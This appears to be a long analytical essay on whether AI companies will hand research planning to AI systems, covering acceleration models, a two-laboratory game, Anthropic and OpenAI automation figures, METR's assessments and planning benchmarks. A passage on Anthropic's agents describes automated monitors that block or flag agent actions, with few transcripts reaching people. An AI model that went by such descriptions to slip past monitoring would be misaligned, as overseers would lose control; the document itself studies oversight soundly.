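AI research differs from other industries because its product can speed up the next round of research. If that effect is strong enough, a company that gains a little speed by handing research planning to AI could pull further and further ahead. Cunningham, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, and his co-authors calculate how strong the effect would have to be for progress to keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stayed the same. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*.

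Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1.

- *The return to research* is the growth in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% of growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a model needs less computing to reach a given ability. Both efficiency and effort have roughly tripled each year, so the estimate is 1.
- *The response of research to AI* is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI models. This is the least certain of the three.
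- *The response of AI to efficiency* is about 6.5, which means that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.

The middle number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. To estimate its current value, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive, and spread that increase over the 16 points gained on the index since early 2025. Since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4, each point raised productivity by about 9%. The product of the three numbers is about 0.56, well short of 1, even though the authors think the survey estimate is very likely too high. But they expect the effect of each point to increase, so they do not rule out crossing the threshold soon.

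Below the threshold, a faster laboratory still gets ahead, but its lead does not keep growing unless it adds people or computing. This weakens the case for handing planning to AI regardless of the drawbacks. The feedback also depends on how long an improvement in AI takes to produce better research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the same feedback mathematically and counts the evaluation, training and deployment of the next system in that time. If those steps take months, saving a day of planning at the end of the process changes little, but saving a day in each of a hundred consecutive experiments would change a lot.

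The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues does not show what the human planner contributes to the result. They explain that any input can become a bottleneck if the others cannot replace it. The inputs they list are human labour, data, and computing for experiments, for running AI workers and for training. If AI lacked research taste, human labour could be the scarce input. A shortage of chips would also weaken the feedback, and an attempt to measure how well researchers and computing can replace each other was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues leave both research taste and the decision to automate for future work.

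They do show why progress might come in spurts. If a process has two necessary parts whose times add up, and AI improves only one, further improvements to that part matter less and less, as in Amdahl's law. In the ten-day cycle, making execution 1% faster at first makes the whole cycle about 0.9% faster. After execution has become 100 times faster, another 1% gains only about 0.08%. Progress then stalls unless AI starts to improve planning, the other part of the cycle.

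### Checking as the slowest step

The slow step that remains could just as well be checking. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, argues mainly that AI agents have made ideas easy to produce, while testing them is still slow and expensive. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team had spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. Google DeepMind's research agent, Co-Scientist, returned the same explanation within two days, as the first of five hypotheses. But the team could recognise it as correct only because they had already done years of laboratory work.

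A laboratory gains less from an AI planner if people still have to check the results. When execution is 100 times faster, adding one day of human checking brings the cycle to 2.09 days with the human planner and 1.29 days with the AI planner, so the speedup from handing over planning falls from 3.8 times to 1.6 times. If the same few people check the results of many projects, throughput might not rise at all, because the AI planner would only lengthen their queue.

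When a laboratory can check only a few ideas, choosing well matters more than choosing quickly, as it also does when chips are fully used. Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. He chose two candidates, and the AI system Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs worked and neither of Peltz's did. Five drugs are far too few to compare planners, and the example comes from the company that built the system. Still, it illustrates how an AI planner could help in a slow field by wasting fewer tests.

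Mathematics and computer science are partial exceptions, because a computer can check a formal proof or run a program. Even so, Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's work on a system for writing proofs, expects "proof indigestion", with AI producing results faster than mathematicians can review them. Automated laboratories could help in other sciences, but they are expensive and suit only some fields, and living cells still take time to grow.

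AI research is closer to mathematics than to biology because many of its experiments end with a score. Other questions are harder to check, such as whether an improvement will hold in a much larger model or whether a safety measure works against an attack that nobody has tried. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up the parts of research that are easy to check first. If they are right, pressure to automate planning would be strongest where results are easiest to score.

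### Two laboratories

Whether a laboratory should hand planning over also depends on its rival. Take two equal laboratories that each choose between a human and an AI planner. Research output is 1 with a human planner and *r* with an AI planner, where *r* = *q* × *T*ₕ/*T*ₐ from the break-even condition. Each laboratory earns 10 points for every unit of its own output, and the two divide another 80 points in proportion to output. Each laboratory also loses *L* points for every handover, whether its own or its rival's, for example because an AI planner's mistakes damage public trust in the whole industry.

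If the AI's experiments are 80% as valuable as the person's (*q* = 0.8), *r* is about 3 when execution is nearly instant and 0.8 when the chips are always busy.

| | Both keep human planners | One hands over: its payoff | One hands over: its rival's payoff | Both hand over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dominant choice, good for both** (*r* = 3, *L* = 5) | 50 each | 85 | 25 | 60 each |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** (*r* = 3, *L* = 20) | 50 each | 70 | 10 | 30 each |
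| **Mistake** (*r* = 0.8, *L* = 5) | 50 each | 39 | 49 | 38 each |

A choice is *dominant* if it is better whatever the rival does. In the first row, handing planning to AI earns a laboratory 85 instead of 50 against a rival with human planners, and 60 instead of 25 against a rival with AI planners. Both laboratories therefore do it, and each earns 60 instead of 50. In the prisoner's dilemma, handing over planning is still dominant, at 70 instead of 50 and 30 instead of 10, but the laboratories end up with 30 each when they could have had 50. In the last row, keeping human planners is dominant, so a laboratory that automates planning harms itself.

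With these payoffs, the gain from handing over is 10(*r* − 1) + 40(*r* − 1)/(*r* + 1) − *L*, whatever the rival does. For *r* = 3 this equals 40 − *L*. Both laboratories are better off after a joint handover only if *L* is below 10, so a loss between 10 and 40 creates a prisoner's dilemma. Above 40, each keeps its human planners. With two-day experiments and some idle chips, *r* is only 1.09, and the speed gain is so small that a loss of 3 points is enough to make human planners the better choice.

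The kind of prize matters as much as the speed. If all 100 points depended on beating the rival and none on the research itself, a joint handover could never leave both laboratories better off. With *r* = 3, every loss up to 25 points would create a dilemma. People who describe AI development as a race have this situation in mind. If customers pay for useful research whoever produces it first, a smaller range of losses creates a dilemma.

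In this game, a laboratory is worse off when a rival automates planning, but the rival's move does not increase what the laboratory would gain by following. The common description of the pressure, in which a rival's move forces a laboratory to follow, therefore applies only under some further condition, such as that the laboratory can survive on 30 points but not on 10. Companies that depend on investors to fund their next round of computing may well be in that position.

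Real laboratories also have to guess both *r* and *L*. A laboratory that overlooks how busy its chips are may believe it is in the first row when it is in the last. Two laboratories with the same technology may also disagree about the danger, and then the one that expects the smaller loss hands over planning first.

If both laboratories automate planning, an outsider cannot tell from this whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because they would also automate if the handover were good for both. Their attitude to a binding agreement to keep human planners would be more informative, since the agreement would raise each laboratory from 30 points to 50 in the dilemma but lower each from 60 to 50 in the first row.

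## Who plans at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI published figures in 2026 on how much of their own research AI now does. People at both companies still choose the research problems. AI has begun to take over re-planning within individual tasks, and at Anthropic this change took only about half a year. It is less clear that human planning has become the bottleneck, because most of the delays the companies describe arise at other steps.

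### Where work piles up at Anthropic

*When AI builds itself*, an essay that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for Anthropic in June 2026, gives the fullest account of these delays. Execution at the company has clearly become faster. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark concede that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

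Anthropic repeats one test with every new model, which allows a cleaner comparison. Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These gains depend on how inefficient the original program was. The test also doesn't measure how well Claude chooses problems, because Anthropic sets the goal and the scoring in advance.

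One incident at Anthropic closely resembles the earlier example of the failed training run. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. Claude chose each test after seeing the result of the last, so it did the re-planning as well as the execution. The engineer chose the problem, though the number of crashing jobs made it an obvious priority.

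Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks that the company's staff gave it in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions and counted one as a success only if the agent clearly completed the task without needing correction.

As code became easier to write, people could no longer keep up with reviewing it. Anthropic calls human code review a new bottleneck and explains it with Amdahl's law. This supports the general idea that people become the slow part of an automated process, although the slow part here is checking. The company has already given some of the reviewing to an AI tool, which reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase. Anthropic tested the tool on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

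A company that gives AI part of a slow human step such as code review might well do the same with planning, but an AI planner would be harder to test. The company can test an AI reviewer on bugs from past incidents that a good reviewer should have caught, but it has no similar list of experiments that a good planner should have ordered.

Anthropic also has more ideas than it can pursue. Favaro and Clark describe an explosion of new ideas, initiatives, tools and simulations among staff who work with Claude, which suggests that machines are not sitting idle until a person thinks of the next experiment. Human planning is still the bottleneck if the company is limited by the attention of the people who choose among the ideas, rather than by computing power. Favaro and Clark do not say which limit applies.

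### How much room human planners leave

Favaro and Clark suggest that setting direction makes up a single-digit percentage of the work, though they offer no measurement. If the share was 5% before AI, and people still do all of it at the old speed, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to 20 times.

In a March 2026 poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as without AI. If direction used to take 5 of every 100 hours of work and still takes 5, then at four times the old speed the same work takes 25 hours, and direction takes up a fifth of them. At 12 times the old speed, the work takes 8.3 hours, and direction takes up 60%. On these assumptions, human planning would already have been a noticeable part of the working day in March, but far from the main limit.

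The result depends heavily on the assumed share. At 9% the ceiling is 11 times, and at 1% it is 100 times.

Favaro and Clark conclude from the small share that progress still accelerates even if Claude never acquires good research taste, because each person can direct far more work than before. If they are right, a company can gain a great deal without automating the planning role, and so has less reason to automate it early.

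They also answer the objection that choosing problems, which people still do, matters most. They argue that ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Claude is good at this kind of work. The argument is convincing for re-planning, since seeing what breaks and trying again means making new decisions after each result. It is weaker for the initial choice of what to enlarge, which may commit a company's computing power for months.

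Anthropic reports large gaps between Claude and skilled people on that kind of choice. It compares Claude's progress to a career in which a new employee fixes a button that someone else reported as broken, a more experienced one investigates why a network slows down, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Claude now handles the first two kinds of task. Anthropic's test of how well models pick the next step in an investigation shows some early progress towards the third, though on much smaller decisions.

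### Three scenarios

The essay ends with three possible futures, which differ in who sets the direction of research.

| Scenario | What AI does | Who sets direction | What limits progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trend stalls | Today's abilities spread through the economy | People, since AI does not acquire the judgement of a great researcher | A missing idea, or the supply of chips and energy |
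| Efficiency gains compound | Most of the work of developing AI | People, who also judge the results | Steps that have not become faster, such as human code review |
| Full recursive self-improvement | Designs and builds its own successors | Mainly AI, while people oversee and verify | Computing power, or how quickly AI finds more efficient methods |

Favaro and Clark consider the first scenario unlikely and think the evidence points to the second, in which humans still plan the research even though AI does most of the other work. So they don't regard the loss of the planning role as automatic.

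How long people would keep setting the direction of research depends on why they do it. If they do it because AI can't do it well enough, the second scenario lasts only until AI improves. If companies have decided that people should do it, the arrangement has to withstand competition. Favaro and Clark leave this open, but they suspect that research taste may be another ability that AI lacks for a time and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes.

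### Decisions in 400,000 coding sessions

The essay describes roles in general terms. The best source for a count of actual decisions is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. These people worked in many occupations, so the study describes how people in general work with an agent and is only indirect evidence about AI researchers.

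The researchers used an AI model to list all the meaningful decisions in each session. The model labelled each decision as planning or execution, using the definitions given earlier, and attributed it to the person or to Claude. In the average session, the person made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

Claude therefore made about three in ten planning decisions, even in sessions where a person was present throughout. It is hard to tell how much influence this gave Claude, because every decision counts equally, from abandoning a design to deciding that one more test would be enough.

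The split of decisions between people and Claude was related to how long Claude worked without further instructions. A typical session had about four turns. In each turn, the person wrote a prompt and Claude then took about ten actions on average. Claude took about eight actions per turn in sessions where people made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. This is consistent with human planning interrupting the work, but people may also leave the planning to Claude mainly on tasks that need few interruptions anyway.

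Some of the results suggest that human direction still adds value. The AI model also rated how well each person understood the task, on a scale from novice to expert. An expert's prompt set off about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice's. Novice sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. Verified success required hard evidence, such as passing tests. The comparison used sessions from the same month with the same kind of work and similar value.

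The gap between intermediate users and experts was modest, so most of the benefit came from a working grasp of the subject. A company that needs only a competent person to direct an agent may therefore replace its best planners with cheaper ones before it hands planning to AI. The model by Demirer and colleagues has a similar outcome, in which a less skilled worker ends up checking a long chain of AI steps.

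AI models judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so the link between them is less certain. A person who writes precise instructions and confirms that the work is right may look both more expert and more successful. Managers had slightly higher verified success than software engineers, and Anthropic similarly suggests this may be because managers are more likely to say when they have got what they asked for.

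The 70% figure probably also overstates how much people plan across all uses of the agent, because the study covered only interactive sessions. It left out automated use, where people are least involved and which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. A session usually starts after someone has decided what to work on, so the planning decisions in the study are mostly about the approach and about when the work is done. The study supports the view that AI already shares in re-planning, but it provides little evidence about who chooses research problems.

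### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three sets of figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well the company can oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The first set is the R&D Automation Index, which the company describes as a prototype.

To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks, in 542 groups, from its staff's work. Mint reports that the evidence came from internal records, including Slack messages. Claude rated the work on Epoch AI's scale of automation levels, and Anthropic compared the ratings with its staff's views.

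The share of work at AL4, where AI leads and a person supervises, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. No measured area had reached AL5, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was at AL3. These figures are the clearest sign that people are giving up some of the re-planning, since AI takes it over between AL3 and AL4.

However, an average over thousands of tasks is a poor guide to who chooses research problems, because such choices are rare. Suppose 150 of the 15,000 tasks, or 1%, consisted of choosing what to study, and every task had equal weight. If people now led all of these choices and later handed every one to Claude, AI would be in charge of the company's research agenda, but the index would rise only from 26% to 27%. A separate figure for the tasks in Epoch AI's "Decide" category would be much more informative than the total.

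The ratings also have weaknesses. Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Written records may also favour the AI, because an agent leaves a full log of what it did, while two researchers who settle the next experiment over lunch may leave no record. A rater who sees only the log could conclude that the agent led the task. Comparing the ratings with staff views can catch some of these errors if staff remember what happened.

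Oversight figures suggest that people at Anthropic review very little of what its agents do. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor examined every action before it was carried out and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week went to people. This monitoring looks for dangerous behaviour and isn't meant to judge whether an experiment is worth running. But a company with this many agents can't have a person follow each one's reasoning.

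In its post on the index, Anthropic adds that it would expect its figures to shift if companies coordinated to slow development of the most advanced AI. This suggests that Anthropic sees its use of AI as partly a response to the industry's pace, which would support the claim about competition. But the remark covers all three sets of figures, so it is weak evidence about planning specifically.

### What OpenAI's agents spend their time on

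According to data OpenAI published on 6 September 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, counting eight hours as a workday. That is almost 25 hours, or about one agent running day and night for each person on average. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people had worked.

AI use is very uneven. The median member of the research organisation used more than $600 worth per day at OpenAI's public prices, while the top tenth each used more than $7,000. The organisation also includes people who manage projects or build infrastructure. An agent-workday measures only running time. In eight hours, an agent might do a week of human work or work on something a person would have abandoned after ten minutes.

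The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, which fits the claim that execution has become faster. OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly, so agents don't explain the whole increase. Agents do seem to have removed one delay, the wait for help from other teams when an experiment failed for technical reasons. Posts in one of the main channels for such requests declined. Several teams that held office hours for researchers reported falling attendance, and one stopped holding them. OpenAI sped up this part of research without giving an agent any say over what to study.

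OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's list of research tasks, measuring it in tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output.

The share of tokens is a poor measure of how much a decision matters, so this doesn't prove that people do the planning. In the failed training run, an instruction to repeat the run on other machines takes about ten words, and the script that carries it out may take hundreds of lines. If an agent writes 50,000 tokens during the investigation and uses 500 of them to choose the tests, planning makes up only 1% of its output, even though the agent has made every re-planning decision.

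The categories can also hide or overstate an agent's influence. An agent that watches a run, notices a jump in the loss and decides to restart from a saved copy has made a planning decision, but its output may count as monitoring. Another agent might write a long research proposal that nobody follows, which would raise the share of output counted as planning without giving the agent any influence. Measuring influence would require a record of which proposals came from agents, which ones people accepted, and how often people changed them first.

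Agents can also write more about planning while its share of their output stays constant. If they write ten times as much as before and planning stays at 1%, they write ten times as much about planning. OpenAI reports that total agent use grew rapidly over the year.

OpenAI's agents still needed considerable steering on tasks that would take a person less than a day. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. Over six months, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the 4 to 8 hour group. OpenAI says that more complex tasks need more steering.

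These figures exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. They also count re-planning, such as suggesting a different experiment, together with other help, such as granting access to a machine or correcting a misunderstanding. The agent may have to wait for a person in either case. If that person is in a meeting, the agent could spend more time waiting than working. This delay gives a company a reason to reduce interventions, whether or not they involve planning.

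OpenAI expects that as automation progresses, the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and limit future progress. This is close to the claim that human planning will become the bottleneck, but OpenAI does not single out planning, and it expects that computing power may also become a more important limit.

### From research intern to automated researcher

In the same publication, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

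By definition, people choose the problem that an intern of this kind works on. The intern is still more than a strictly short-horizon worker, because a task of several days involves many choices about what to try next. Judging by the intervention figures, people often help with those choices. OpenAI bases its claim to have reached the goal on its own measurements, and the figure of more than half comes from tasks shorter than the longest ones in the definition.

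OpenAI describes the automated researcher as working under human *supervision*, rather than direction, to advance AI research, including research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Someone who directs a task says what to do next, but a supervisor may only approve or stop what the system has decided. This is the difference between AL3 and AL4 on Epoch AI's scale. If the wording is deliberate, OpenAI plans to hand over a good deal of re-planning by 2028. It has not said whether the automated researcher would also choose which problems to work on.

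OpenAI says that, for now, people set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Most of these last decisions are what Pistillo and colleagues call authorization. The first two tasks are direction-setting, and a company could hand them over to AI without changing who signs off on a release. OpenAI also says that whether to continue towards full recursive self-improvement must depend on its ability to preserve human control and on informed democratic choices.

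OpenAI's stated reasons for automating research include cheaper advanced AI, better defences against dangerous systems and faster work on safety, but not competition. This is only weak evidence that competition isn't driving the handover, since a company has little reason to say its rivals forced it into a research programme. The deadline is consistent with a race, but a company with no rivals might also set one to motivate its staff.

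### How far to trust the companies' figures

Both companies chose what to measure and measured it themselves. Anthropic is also preparing to go public, so it has reason to look fast to investors as well as careful to governments. Outside evaluators have examined some of Anthropic's evidence and found errors in both directions.

In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR criticised a staff survey on the use of the company's models. Anthropic had used the survey to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about this risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted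 one missing answer as a negative one.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself and knew of no public reports of the model automating any key field, which persuaded it that the model could not automate research. It recommended larger samples, finer answer options and other sources of evidence that would give earlier warning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* accounts for planned corrections to the Risk Report but keeps the main criticism, and states that its conclusions do not apply to Mythos Preview.

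METR's other objection, which is more important for the planning role, is that Anthropic's argument concentrated on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before that. Researchers may say in a survey that AI can't replace a researcher, even when they already direct several times as much work as before.

In the separate March poll, 130 staff compared their output with what they would have produced without AI, on projects they would have worked on either way. The median answer was four times as much output with AI, but Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. It notes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and cites METR's finding that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

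METR published more independent evidence on 5 November 2026 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It had access to internal data for about eleven weeks and interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible. It attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty.

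People still directed research during this time. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports METR's finding that human researchers remained in control and used AI mainly as an assistant. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

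Human planners therefore did not prevent a large acceleration. This counts against the strongest version of the bottleneck claim, that further gains require handing planning over to AI. Human planning could still have slowed progress, since nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have moved with AI planners. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next twelve months, but Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

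METR's estimate is far below what staff reported. In informal Slack polls in October, employees estimated that Anthropic's latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

A rough calculation shows how large the second effect would have to be. If staff were right about how much faster AI makes the work it helps with, and the company as a whole became 1.9 times faster, as METR estimated from benchmark scores, then by Amdahl's law about 48% of the original work would still be running at its old speed. The staff and METR estimates have different baselines, because staff compared themselves with having no AI, while METR compared the company with a period when it already used some. Even if about half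 of the process has not become faster, the calculation does not show whether that half consists of planning, checking or waiting for chips. Staff may also have overestimated their own speed.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration overall. METR's estimate might be too high, because the benchmarks it relies on measure tasks that are easy to check and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Research taste is hard to check, so higher benchmark scores don't necessarily mean that Claude has become a better planner.

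Readers also have to take much of METR's judgement on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the assessment, and METR says it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that revealing what drives the acceleration could help others speed up. Any competitive pressure to automate planning would therefore also give companies a reason to keep the best evidence of it secret.

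A direct test of the bottleneck claim would measure how long it takes a person to decide what to do next after an experiment finishes, and compare that with how long approved experiments wait for chips. Companies could probably get both figures from their own records. Lines of code, agent-workdays, token shares and automation levels cannot replace these figures, because a company could score high on all four whether the bottleneck was human decisions or chips.

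## Whether models can choose the next experiment

Even if human decisions slow research down, a company gains from automating them only if AI can make them well enough. The eight researchers Owen interviewed for Epoch AI in *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) doubted that it could. All eight expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on coding and debugging. Owen rated these tasks as easier to automate, and choosing research directions as harder because it needs deep reasoning and new ideas. He rated detailed planning, which includes planning experiments and setting priorities, as unclear because the researchers disagreed about how formulaic it is.

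The interviewees were right about the order but mostly too cautious about the speed. Only two predicted that agents would write code and run experiments from a plain description within five years, and agents at Anthropic and OpenAI were doing much of this after two years. The uncertainty is now about detailed planning, which is close to what this account calls re-planning. Interviewees suggested testing it by checking whether AI can respond to experimental results with sensible follow-ups, and several groups built tests of this kind in 2026.

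### Anthropic's 129 detours

Anthropic tested its models in four steps, using real work sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers and Claude investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing.

1. In each session, Anthropic found a moment when the researcher took a detour, pursuing a direction that led the session off course before it recovered.
2. It showed a model only the work from before the detour.
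3. It asked the model what it would do next.
4. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Each figure is based on 129 moments and has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

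Both figures come only from cases in which the researcher had chosen poorly, so neither shows that a model plans better than a researcher. Anthropic acknowledges this and presents the cases mainly as a way to compare models over time.

It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. The models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. This is some evidence that the judge doesn't simply favour AI, since such a judge would have favoured it here too. The result also gives a rough idea of how much the selection of moments matters. If a model wins 64% of the time on detours and 20% on strong moves, detours would have to make up 68% of all decisions for it to win half overall. If they make up 10%, it wins 24%.

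That calculation is crude because many decisions are neither detours nor strong moves, and a suggestion that doesn't beat a strong move may still equal it. Counting wins also ignores how much each one matters, and avoiding one detour could save two days. A model with this record might be a useful adviser, although the researcher would not know at the time which of her decisions were detours.

A fair comparison would select decisions at random, before anyone knew how they turned out. It would give both planners the same information, whereas Anthropic's researchers may have known things that never came up in the session. It would also carry out both choices. Anthropic's judge had the result of the researcher's step but had to predict the result of the model's, and it may have rated suggestions higher if they resembled the eventual solution.

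*The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) solved part of the last problem by using records of AI agents that had attempted the same task more than once. Where two attempts diverged and only one succeeded, both directions had a known outcome. The resulting test asks a model to choose between two directions without seeing what followed. It has 502 questions, including some based on detours within a single attempt. The model must answer each question correctly with the options in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. However, the mistakes in these records were made by other AI agents, so the score does not measure how models compare with people.

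### People and models with the same budget

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) came much closer to a fair comparison. It compared 24 human experts with 20 models on eight research tasks, on topics such as choosing training data for a language model. The planner, whether a person or a model, only described experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI coder wrote the code, ran each experiment on a single chip and reported back, without knowing whether the planner was a person or a model. Each attempt could use at most 40 hours of computing and 120 hours in total. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

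The main measure is the *compute multiplier*. If the human baseline needs 40 hours of computing to reach a given score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts, including their pay.

In the worked example, when the chips were always busy, an AI planner had to choose experiments at least as well as a person. The best model meets that demanding condition on these tasks, but the experts designed their experiments without AI help. A laboratory would be choosing between an AI planner and a researcher who can ask an AI for suggestions, and that researcher might do better than a person or an AI working alone.

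The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. The quality of the final result, regardless of the compute used, still doubles about every 15 months. Recent models have therefore improved mainly by reaching good results sooner.

The tasks also suit models in some ways, because they run on one chip and give the planner a quick, reliable score for each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts never tried the harder versions, so their results might have fallen too.

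None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. Neither did any of the experts' submissions, 72% of which combined existing methods. The tasks seem to reward skilful recombination, so they can't show whether people are more inventive than models.

People did have an advantage in telling real results from chance, which matters when deciding whether to stop a line of work. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to check whether a result was due to chance. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea halfway. A planner that rarely repeats runs might end the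 investigation of the failed training run because the jump, by chance, did not recur.

Better choices of experiment also speed up AI progress. Jaffe and Sherburn added this effect to Cunningham and colleagues' calculation of self-sustaining acceleration, assuming that planning improves as quickly in full-scale research as on the eight tasks. If AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, progress would sustain itself for most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the return to better researchers. If a third of the money still went to people, progress would sustain itself only for the upper half of those values, and for none of them once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations. If they are roughly right, a company hoping for a lead that keeps growing has a reason to automate the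 last human steps.

### Predicting a result without running the experiment

A planner who can predict an experiment's result can use the computing for a less certain one. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested models' ability to make such predictions on 288 ideas for improving or worsening solutions to eight machine-learning tasks. AI models proposed the ideas and carried them out, and each idea's effect on the score was measured. Five models then predicted the new score from the current code, its score and the proposed change.

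Opus 5.5, the most accurate of the five models, correctly predicted the direction of the change for 82% of the ideas. Its *R*² was 0.49, meaning that predictions and results shared about half of their variation. All five underestimated large effects. Under a simple statistical model, picking the idea with the highest prediction yields √*R*² of the gain from the best idea, or 70% for Opus 5.5. Such predictions would help a laboratory choose which ideas to test when it has too few chips to test them all, but they could not replace the experiments.

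Two features of the design limit what the result shows about planning. Half of the ideas came from a request to make the score worse, but a real planner has to choose among ideas that all look promising, which is probably harder. Bansal and colleagues also did not ask people to make the same predictions.

On 1,173 experiments from their own tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn found that models had a similar, middling ability to predict scores. Models have closed about half of the gap between a naive forecaster, who predicts that each score will equal the previous one, and a perfect forecaster, who would still make some errors because identical runs give different scores. On the current trend, they would close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

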